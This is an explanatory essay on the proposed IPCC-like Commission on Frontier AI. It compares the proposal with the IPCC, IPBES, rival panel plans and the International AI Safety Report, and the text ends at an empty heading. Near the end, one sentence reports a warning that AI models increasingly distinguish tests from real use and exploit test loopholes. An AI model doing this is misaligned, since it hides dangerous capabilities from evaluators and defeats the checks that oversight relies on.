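# The Commission on Frontier AI: the proposal for an IPCC-like body for AI

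## What was the Commission on Frontier AI meant to do?

The Commission on Frontier AI is a proposed international body of experts that would review research on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and report to governments on what researchers agree on, what they dispute and what nobody yet knows. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed it in July 2023 in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They modelled it partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose member governments commission and approve reports on climate science. No government has founded a commission of that name, but two later efforts do much of what it would have done: the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and a scientific panel on AI whose 40 members the UN General Assembly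 appointed in February 2026.

Five of the eleven authors, including the lead author, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, worked for or under contract to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies whose systems the Commission would study. The others held university posts, among them Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, whom the UK government later commissioned to chair the Safety Report. The group wrote mostly about "advanced AI", which they defined only as highly capable, general-purpose systems, with no threshold of computing power or test performance. A fixed threshold would have dated quickly because, by their account, models considered "frontier" a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

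Many people at the time were reaching for analogies with aviation or nuclear energy. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post that accompanied the paper, called such analogies a useful start but warned that AI would be unlike those technologies. So the group worked from tasks to institutions. They listed eight functions that someone might need to perform internationally, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as computer chips, and sorted them into four possible bodies. Besides the Commission there were three:

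- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop or acquire cutting-edge AI and open it to societies that the market serves badly.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that large-scale technical work on safety requires.

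Demand for a standards body has continued since the paper was published. In October 2026, around 400 researchers called for one with enforcement powers, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

### Why agreement among experts might matter

The case for the Commission started from sharp disagreement among experts. Ho and colleagues pointed to two texts from the preceding weeks. One was a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that treated extinction from AI as a risk to take seriously. The other was a *Nature* editorial that urged readers, in its headline, to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In a survey from the same year, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views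 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. Half the respondents therefore put the chance at 5% or less, and a minority must have put it much higher.

Ho and colleagues argued that this disagreement matters because the risks cross borders. People in one country can misuse a system built in another, and an accident can spread, so even a state that regulates well depends on what others do. States that cannot agree on whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree on measures against it. Ho and colleagues expected the problem to grow as the effects of AI multiplied.

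Timing makes it harder, because some of the dangers may call for international action before they appear. Governments had no widely accepted account of where AI development was heading, or even of the paths it might take. A government that waited for proof might get it only when the harm occurred. The UN panel's first report, which Bengio presented as co-chair three years later, used the same reasoning. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarizes the report as saying that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but may get clear evidence only after the chance to act has gone.

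The Commission was meant to help an internationally representative group of experts agree on an account of AI's opportunities and risks. If they did, governments might all come to want measures to reduce the risks, and could prepare for trends with more confidence. Ho and colleagues called this a promising first step, but claimed only that consensus could make action easier.

That caution is warranted, because the last step in the argument is the weakest. Agreement about a danger leads to joint action only if ignorance or doubt was holding states back. Elsewhere in the paper, Ho and colleagues describe another obstacle, which is that the large geopolitical benefits of rapid AI development may discourage states from regulating it. Two rival governments could accept the same report on the risks and each still refuse to slow down first. The paper's chart of functions and aims shows this limit.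 The extract below lists consensus-building alongside three of the other functions.

| Aim | Build consensus | Distribute access to AI | Set safety standards | Monitor compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread beneficial technology | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harmonize regulation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ensure safe development and use | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Manage geopolitical risk factors | No | Maybe | No | Yes |

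Consensus-building is the only one of the eight functions with a plain "yes" for both spreading benefits and safety. (Safety research gets only a "maybe" for safety.) The table's "no" for harmonizing regulation is a little too stark. Ho and colleagues suggest that broad agreement about risks could help persuade states to join a standards regime, and that without this agreement states may see little reason to adopt the standards, so a Commission would help indirectly. They describe no similar indirect effect on geopolitical rivalry. The functions with a "yes" in that row are monitoring and the control of inputs, both of which belong to the Governance Organization.

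### How the Commission would work

The Commission's main product would be scientific assessments, reports in which experts review existing research and state how firmly it supports each conclusion, without doing new research. Ho and colleagues suggested four subjects: ways to unlock AI's potential for sustainable development, the effects of regulation on innovation, the distribution of AI's benefits, and the "dual-use" capabilities of advanced systems, which can be used for harm as well as good. Only the last is about safety in the narrow sense, so the Commission was meant to advise on how to benefit from AI as much as to warn of its dangers.

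The paper said the commission should be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", a formula borrowed from climate science. The IPCC (2024) explains that its own reports may set out risks under different scenarios and discuss the implications of various responses, but do not tell policymakers what to do. A similar AI assessment could describe how much a model helps someone make a chemical weapon and what the drawbacks of restricting access would be, but it would leave the choice to governments. However, the paper's own list of subjects includes how dual-use capabilities "ought to be managed", and it is hard to see how a panel could answer that without recommending something.

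Ho and colleagues wanted the bodies that make the main decisions to have broad geographic representation, so that governments everywhere would regard the results as legitimate. The members of the working groups that write the reports should be mostly scientists who work at the cutting edge of the technology and can keep reinterpreting it as it changes. There should also be a clear buffer between these experts and policymakers, because policymakers act on the political and economic interests of their states.

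The paper proposes no matching buffer between the experts and AI companies. This is a gap, because many people at the cutting edge of AI work for those companies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, warns that frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems conservatively. It treats as unsolved the question of how to shield an assessment body from such pressure without losing the legitimacy that broad participation brings.

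### Thin science and political pressure

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that an assessment could be difficult because there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. For comparison, they cited the latest IPCC assessment, which 234 scientists from 66 states had written on the basis of 14,000 papers. AI also changes quickly, and much of what governments want to know concerns systems that do not exist yet. It is unclear how well experts can predict such systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that survey answers shift substantially with the wording of the question, and that experts have no track record in predicting artificial general intelligence that anyone could use to calibrate their forecasts.

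Ho and colleagues proposed that the Commission help create the science it lacked. It could organize conferences and workshops and publish research agendas to draw more researchers to the neglected questions. They also imagined it merging over time with the AI Safety Project, with either the Commission taking on its own research or the Project starting to write syntheses. Either change would make the Commission less like the IPCC, which does no research.

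They also suggested that the Commission begin with a "Conceptual Framework", as IPBES had done. IPBES is the intergovernmental body that assesses research on nature and its benefits to people, and its framework was its first public product. *The IPBES Conceptual Framework* (Díaz, Demissew and colleagues, 2015) describes the framework as a highly simplified model of how nature and human societies interact. It has six linked elements, among them nature, the direct drivers of change, institutions and a good quality of life. It helps ecologists, economists and holders of indigenous knowledge see where their work fits, and it makes assessments of different regions comparable. Research on AI risk is similarly scattered, so a shared framework has clear appeal, but developing one takes time. Governments established IPBES in April 2012 and adopted its framework in December 2013, after an online consultation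 and a series of workshops. On that timetable, a Commission founded in July 2023 would have adopted its framework in March 2025.

The other worry was politicization, in which states' interests shape the findings or how they are received. Broad representation gives a report legitimacy, but it also brings in governments with opposed interests, and under the IPCC's system those governments nominate the experts. Climate science can withstand this because it is a mature discipline, with well-established results that can be used to challenge a nominee who strays far from the evidence. Ho and colleagues observed that AI has no equally robust discipline to act as a buffer. A representative Commission might therefore agree on very little, or only on statements too general to guide anyone. If legitimacy were the primary concern, they noted, the Commission could adopt the IPCC's practice of having delegates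 and scientists approve key texts line by line.

They wrote that the Commission's aim is "worthwhile in most circumstances", but that a Commission may not be able to build consensus effectively, especially if it seeks broad political representation. The pace of change might require something nimbler, such as scientific advisory panels with less formal structure and less political authority.

That fallback has a drawback that the paper does not examine. States can more easily ignore a loose panel's findings when they dislike them, and authority across many governments was the reason for wanting an international commission in the first place. One later answer, proposed in a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, was to split the work between two bodies. The UN would run a broad process on a cycle of several years, with deep involvement from member states, while a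 separate international body continued to produce annual assessments limited to the risks of advanced AI.

### Earlier and rival versions

Ho and colleagues did not claim to have invented the idea. A literature review by the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, covers forty-seven proposals for new AI institutions and groups the Commission with an older scheme for an intergovernmental panel on AI, under "scientific consensus-building". Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, had argued for such a panel five years before the Commission was proposed, and had noted a difficulty that a Commission would also face: much writing on AI appears outside peer-reviewed journals, so assessors must decide which of it to trust.

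Governments had also tried something similar. In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the IPCC, as WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* recounts. Canada's Prime Minister published a mandate under which the panel would produce reports and assessments at its members' request, guide the "responsible adoption" of AI, and cover everything from data privacy to the future of work. Just over a year later its founders renamed it the Global Partnership on AI, and by the launch in June 2020 its purpose had changed. Science|Business described a body whose experts would conduct research and pilot projects, which is different from assessing what existing research supports. In July 2024 the Partnership joined forces with the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The Partnership now has 46 member countries and the European Union,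 according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. China is not a member. Ho and colleagues counted the Partnership's expert reports as early efforts at consensus and evidently thought there was room for more.

Three months after their paper, more famous people proposed a rival plan. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), a *Financial Times* article of 19 October, called for an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt had run Google. On 27 October, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller outline. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

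The panel Suleyman and Schmidt proposed would have been narrower than the Commission, dealing with safety and security and leaving all other questions, including the sharing of benefits, to other forums. Computer scientists and researchers would have staffed and led it, with no diplomats or political appointees, whereas Ho and colleagues wanted an intergovernmental body with broad representation at the top. Neither body was to make policy. Suleyman and Schmidt also wanted the panel to do no primary research, to avoid conflicts of interest, while Ho and colleagues were open to the Commission taking it on later. The longer outline of the panel makes that limit somewhat less clear, since the panel was to help produce metrics where none existed and advance new benchmarks for AI progress.

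The proposals differ most in how they treat AI companies. Suleyman and Schmidt saw that businesses hold much of the relevant knowledge, and they wanted the panel to be a trusted body to which leading developers would report, voluntarily at first. In return, Suleyman and colleagues promised to protect corporate intellectual property. Ho and colleagues had discussed access to companies' models only as a problem for the AI Safety Project. It would have been just as pressing for a Commission short of published science, because some of the best evidence about frontier systems is held by the firms that build them.

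The rival plan was never set up under its own name either, but within days a head of government made the same comparison with the IPCC. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, Rishi Sunak cited the IPCC as an inspiration and said he would propose a global expert panel at the coming summit. The countries and organisations attending would nominate the panel's members, and it would publish a report on the state of AI science.

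## How does the IPCC work, and how well does its model fit AI?

Both 2023 proposals and Sunak's speech that October took the IPCC as their example. The UN's environment and weather agencies created it in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries, according to the Met Office's *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*. Its authors are volunteers. Governments play a larger part than in an ordinary expert panel, since they decide what each report will cover and later negotiate its summary sentence by sentence. Ho and colleagues left open how much of this an AI commission should copy.

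### One report from start to finish

A full assessment has three main reports, from working groups on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. A synthesis report then draws them together. The table follows the physical science report in the sixth assessment, the latest the IPCC has completed. Its dates and counts come from the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) and the background notes it published with the report.

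| Stage | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Experts draft an outline | May 2017 |
| Governments approve the outline | September 2017 |
| Nominations for authors close | October 2017 |
| The IPCC selects the authors | January 2018 |
| Experts review the first draft (23,462 comments) | April to June 2019 |
| Experts and governments review the second draft (51,387 comments) | March to June 2020 |
| Cut-off for newly accepted papers | 31 January 2021 |
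| Governments comment on the final draft (3,158 comments) | By June 2021 |
| Governments approve the summary | 26 July to 6 August 2021 |
| Publication | 9 August 2021 |

Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the scientists who lead the IPCC) nominate people for the outline meeting and later for the author teams. The Bureau picks the authors for expertise and for a balance of regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. Under the rules in the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, authors give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use reports from governments and industry if they check the quality themselves. They attach a standard phrase to each main finding to show how confident they are. They must consider every review comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies. By the IPCC's count, 1,891 experts and 47 governments sent comments on this report, so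 about three-quarters of member governments sent none.

At the final meeting, governments "accept" the long report as a whole, without editing it, but they "approve" the short summary for policymakers line by line.

Ho and colleagues gave figures for the whole assessment (234 scientists, 66 states and 14,000 papers) that describe only this one report. (The Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy* also gives 66 countries, but the IPCC's own figure is 64.) The other two working groups had 270 and 239 authors, for a total of about 740, and the report on cutting emissions alone cited more than 18,000 sources. Ho and colleagues therefore understated the scale of the IPCC's work, by roughly two-thirds if measured by number of authors, and their concern that AI had too little research to assess was, if anything, too mild.

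Assessments come out about every six years. The seventh began in July 2023, and governments have agreed to publish its synthesis in 2029.

### What approval buys, and what it costs

In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes the approval sessions she observed. Delegates go through the summary with tracked changes while the authors sit on a podium and judge each requested change against the underlying report. When a few delegations object to a sentence, they may discuss it with the authors in the corridor, which the IPCC calls a huddle. When many object, the chair sets up a formal side meeting that one rich and one developing country run together. Silence in the room counts as agreement. If no wording satisfies everyone, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the sentence.

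Approving the summaries gives governments ownership of the findings. Participants generally expect governments not to reopen debate on approved sentences elsewhere, above all in the UN climate negotiations. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in court, where it helps that the defendant's own government approved the text.

The drawback is that the summary may contain less. In the fifth assessment, governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both were relevant to the negotiations then under way for the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained afterwards that they had produced a summary by policymakers rather than for them. But authors also have some power. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign,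 and the delegates found a compromise the next day.

There is also a limit to how far governments can dilute the summary, because everything in it must have a basis in the full reports. Bremer and Wagner (2025) found in *A Model at its Limits* that IPCC authors, especially physical scientists, saw this rule as a real defence. Governments therefore do most of their damage by leaving things out, but readers can still find the missing material in the full reports.

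Governments do not always treat the findings they approve as their own. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text "welcoming" the report.

### The fight over the seventh assessment

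Governments also decide when the reports come out, and for almost three years they have been unable to agree on a timetable. Under the Paris Agreement, countries periodically take stock of their collective progress, and the next stocktake ends in late 2028. Many governments want all three main reports in time for it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of a later date, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa. That meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable.

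Developing countries say they need more time to review and approve the drafts. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which would leave under three years for the work. Bomzan also reports the view that fitting the science to a political deadline would itself politicize it. The sides are only ten months apart at most, since the four timetables on offer in October put the last of the three reports between September 2028 and July 2029.

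The quarrel has spread to money, because some countries object to budgets that seem to favour one timetable. Early in December governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session. They met online, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part. Governments put off the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had said that publication by the end of 2028 required a decision before the end of 2026, so by that reckoning the stocktake will go ahead without some of the new science.

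On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from a long list of organizations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists both the IPCC and IPBES among them. In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House said that many of these bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". American scientists can still take part in the IPCC's work, and AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work* describes an alliance of US academic institutions that helps to nominate them. But an AI body modeled on the IPCC would need support from the United States, which is leaving the IPCC and whose companies build many of the most capable AI systems.

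### Two looser models

IPBES, the biodiversity body whose Conceptual Framework Ho and colleagues admired, has much the same structure as the IPCC but looser rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that IPBES forms and dissolves working groups as needed, and that it draws on indigenous and local knowledge and on reports from governments and non-profits. Governments approve its summaries, but usually go through them in less detail than they do at the IPCC. This flexibility has made its work somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy, and a 2019 review suggested that IPBES do more to inform policymaking.

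The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) gives governments a smaller role than the IPCC does. They supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The UN General Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which gives them some authority. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, only 31 countries sit on the committee, and the committee avoids both safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. These are fair points, but a limited role for governments looks more attractive after the IPCC's last three years than it did in 2024.

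### Where the comparison with climate strains

AI changes much faster than the climate does. The IPCC's physical science report took four years and three months from outline meeting to publication. A report published in December 2026 on the same schedule would have had its outline meeting in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Dropping line-by-line approval would save little time, since the approval session took only twelve days. Most of the time went on choosing authors, drafting and answering comments, so a faster body would need fewer authors and fewer rounds of review. The best defence of the IPCC model is that it also allows for narrower reports, such as the three special reports it published between October 2018 and September 2019. Even those were slow by the standards of AI, since the one on 1.5°C appeared almost three years after the Paris conference that requested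 it.

Another objection to the IPCC model is that the science of AI is unsettled. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first and reached consensus only through sustained effort. That is partly right. Doubt about human-caused warming was widespread when the IPCC began, and its reports also steered researchers towards open questions, such as how stable the climate had been in the past. But Bremer and Wagner, who interviewed nine IPCC contributors, found that most had never shared the doubts, and that those involved from the start often thought the basic picture was clear by 1990. Their sample was small, mostly senior and mostly European. Still, AI specialists in 2023 did not agree on the basic picture of their own field.

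Seeking consensus can also hide the extreme risks that an AI assessment would be meant to examine. Bremer and Wagner describe how the IPCC cuts off the most extreme results when it summarizes many climate models. Bommasani concedes that a search for agreement may play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An AI panel could deal with this by reporting the spread of opinion and by looking for agreement on what evidence would settle a question. Bommasani's example is the marginal risk test, which judges a freely downloadable model by the danger it adds to what people could already do without it. Experts have broadly accepted this test but still disagree about the results.

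A panel may not be able to get the evidence it needs, because AI companies hold so much of it, including test results and data on how people use their systems. Oil companies can lobby against climate policy, but they can't withhold the world's temperature readings. The IPCC's rule on industry reports lets authors use what a company publishes but doesn't give them access to what it withholds. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the government AI safety institutes, collect data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymize it before publication. Laws could require companies to report, or protect those that report honestly. Without such laws, I expect a panel would get only the data that companies are happy to share, and would find it hard to complain because it depends on them.

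Better procedures would help least with the objection about geopolitical rivalry. Pouget and colleagues think AI is more deeply entangled than climate change with geopolitical tension and national strategy. Climate science also had powerful opponents. In the IPCC's early years, observers recorded many attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to keep attention on what remained uncertain, but the reports still reached clear conclusions. Rivals can also cooperate on assessment when they cooperate on little else. China, for example, is among the countries that nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ho and colleagues suggested that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. This gives some hope that rivals could agree on the findings, even if they don't agree on what to do about them.

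Scope is another problem. Many poorer countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its dangers, and Pouget and colleagues put France and China among the countries that care about building up their own industries. Such governments may feel that a report on risks alone doesn't address their priorities. Covering the benefits too would bring them in, but it would make the report slower and give governments more to disagree about, and countries worried about the dangers might feel that the others were obscuring them. The obvious answer is to divide the work among groups, as the IPCC does, but its three working groups have at times used different concepts and divided the world into different regions, and some subjects have been missed because they didn't clearly belong to any one group.

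### Splitting the work in two

Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single body can do everything people want from an AI assessment, because these goals conflict. Fast, technically deep work requires a fairly small group of independent scientists, but political acceptance requires many governments, whose involvement slows the work and may weaken it. Rigour usually means relying on peer-reviewed research, but accepting nothing else would exclude the newest evidence. Their paper came out of a workshop in July 2024, and one of its core contributors, Robert Trager, had also co-written the Commission proposal.

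Their remedy was to divide the work between two reports. The UN's report would follow a process close to the IPCC's, with scientists and officials writing together over several years. They thought this process valuable in itself, because the officials would get to know one another and use what they learned in other negotiations. Independent academics would have the final say over the annual report on advanced AI, and governments might only endorse the list of questions. That freedom would let the academics attempt forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be tempted to bargain over.

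The annual report needed a permanent host, and each of the three candidates had a drawback. The OECD had the experience but looked like a club of rich countries. A network of AI safety institutes would have expertise and close contact with industry, but very few members. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was independent and global, but its funding was uncertain. Pouget and colleagues advised against the UN as host, but wrote that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led scientific report was probably the most viable.

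I find the diagnosis convincing, especially given the IPCC's present difficulties, but the remedy only moves the conflict. If the annual report states a danger plainly and the UN's negotiated summary softens it, each government can quote whichever it likes. Bommasani similarly argues that parallel efforts are usually harmless in research but may fragment a consensus. Pouget and colleagues proposed a formal agreement between the two bodies, with shared advisers and staff, while preventing either from delaying the other. They also noted that a good report can have influence without any formal link. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, had such influence.

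### Does agreed science lead to action?

Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding necessary for progress on problems such as climate change, though no guarantee of it. The history of the ozone layer suggests that "necessary" needs some qualification. Ho and colleagues listed the UN Environment Programme's Scientific Assessment Panel, which reviews ozone research, among the institutions similar to their Commission. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-destroying chemicals, in 1987, before that panel existed and before researchers had firmly established what was causing the hole over Antarctica. An earlier international review had informed the negotiators. The panel's reports then helped governments tighten the limits, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the main chemicals. It helped a great deal that a few companies made most of these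 chemicals and could sell substitutes.

Climate change has been assessed far more, but efforts to limit it have been much less successful. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, played a decisive part in creating the UN climate convention two years later, and its fifth prepared the way for the Paris Agreement. Yet emissions and atmospheric carbon dioxide kept rising. Bremer and Wagner report that this gap between knowledge and action has led some scholars to call for abandoning the IPCC's mission. They add, fairly, that one cannot blame the IPCC for governments' inaction.

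Scientific assessments helped states write treaties on both ozone and climate, and how much states then did seems to have depended on the cost of acting. Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI has few producers. But it has no easy substitute, and governments expect far more from it than they did from refrigerants.

### Rejecting the model, or replacing it

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, opposed creating a similar body for AI because of the IPCC's record. In *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, a response to Eric Schmidt, CEI senior fellow James Broughel called the idea a "historic mistake". He argued that the IPCC exaggerates risks and downplays uncertainty, and that such official bodies push scientists into an artificial consensus. His colleague Jessica Melugin added that global regulation rarely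 achieves its goals.

IPCC insiders describe a habit of caution that tends to understate climate change, which fits poorly with the charge of exaggeration. Pouget and colleagues likewise mention accusations that political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. Melugin's point is about regulation, and an assessment body does not regulate. Broughel's worry about conformity is more serious for AI than for climate, because in a young field the minority may well be right. Published comments and explicit statements of uncertainty offer some protection, as long as authors do not feel pressured to agree.

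Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, would keep the aim of consensus but give scientists the job of reaching it. Bommasani proposed experiments at NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024. These were a year-round working group, a special track for papers that seek agreement on policy questions, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The suggested subjects were modest and technical, such as which tests of AI models can be trusted and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

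This would be cheap to try, and quicker than anything that needs 195 governments. But NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani acknowledged this and thought conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers would be enough, which seems optimistic when the conference would be discussing how to regulate its sponsors. Governments would also have no ownership of the result. Bommasani did not want the conference to take over writing assessments, though, and considered the Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence already available. The report could also inform governments of any agreement researchers reached elsewhere, Bommasani thought.

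## How close does the International AI Safety Report come to the proposal?

Within a week of Sunak's speech, the idea of an expert panel had become a plan for a report. Countries at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support a study of what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio had co-written the Commission proposal that July, and two of his co-authors, Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe, later informally reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition. These overlaps do not show that the proposal led to the report. The IPCC had a more direct influence. When the UK government announced the report's guiding principles in February 2024, it said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired them.

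The first mandate lasted only a year. Bengio's team produced an interim report for a summit in Seoul and a full one for a summit in Paris. They then began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions because the field was moving too fast for a single yearly publication, as Bengio (2025) explained in the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. That update came out in October 2025, and the chair's office announced another in November with *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second full edition followed in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. The numbers below come from Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) and *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

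| Edition | Date | Experts | Who nominated the advisory panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Second full | February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The United States was the country that dropped out. The UK Government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, still lists an American nominee, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. When the second edition appeared, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final one. It is unclear whether the Americans objected to the content or were withdrawing from international bodies generally, as they had from the IPCC a month before. In any case, backing the report mainly means nominating someone to the panel.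 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

Neither Bengio nor the British government appears to have announced a third edition. Bengio said at the New Delhi summit that he was committed to supporting such reports in future, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

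### Who decides what goes in

The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets the rules for the first report and gives the chair the final say over its scope, writers and exact wording. The chair also appoints senior advisers, who for the 2026 edition included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. More than 30 people wrote that edition, most of them from universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups.

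Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, which must meet at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Some of their nominees are professors and others are officials, and Japan chose the chief technology officer of Sony. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides. Anyone who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has an appendix of this kind, with two notes from Ireland's nominee. The contents pages of the two full editions list no such appendix.

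A secretariat handles the administration. It sits in Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), with some staff at Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. According to the UK Government's web page *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the British government agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home. The same page denies that any government or company influenced the content, and Bengio wrote that Britain had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. The secretariat also advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers and coordinates the edits that follow the panel's comments. The AI Security Institute itself tests frontier models, so it has a professional interest in what the report says about such tests.

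Because the field moves quickly, the rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, provided they are "high-quality". The rules do not define the term, so the writers have to judge. As a safeguard, the interim report's reference list puts an asterisk next to anything an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. Readers can then see when a claim about a company's product rests on that company's word.

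Bengio's team kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence for the next one, on the grounds that they had driven most of the recent progress and had also researched the risks. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed the 2026 draft, and the writers could accept or reject their comments. This process separates experts from industry more than Ho and colleagues had proposed.

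### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 edition is meant to help governments with what Bengio's team call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Bengio had run into a version of this problem with the first full edition. Writing finished on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in late January, OpenAI announced test results showing that its o3 model did far better than earlier systems in programming and scientific reasoning. It also achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front reminding readers that AI had gained capabilities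 since the text was written. He could say little about what this meant for the risks, since nobody outside the company had information about how o3 performed in the real world.

The discussion of biological weapons in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how the report deals with uncertainty. It says that AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. It also says that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. According to the report, it remains hard to assess how much material barriers still stop people who want these weapons. The summary gives no probability of an attack.

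This is careful but easy to misread. A test that fails to rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists, but a hurried minister could take the second statement for proof. The finding does show that the developers chose one side of the dilemma and acted before they had proof.

The section on jobs has a different kind of uncertainty, because economists disagreed mainly about what would come next. Employment data showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Some economists expected new jobs to make up for the losses, while others thought widespread automation could cut employment and wages considerably.

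The 2026 edition covers the future of AI itself through four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute. Pouget and colleagues wanted independent academics to be free to attempt this sort of work.

The International AI Safety Report describes the dilemma but can't tell a government how much evidence is enough, because its rules bar it from recommending policies. One partial solution, which India's technology minister singled out in a foreword, is the "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises in advance to take a certain precaution if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. Such commitments depend on reliable tests, and the same edition warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

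### Faster and more independent than the Commission

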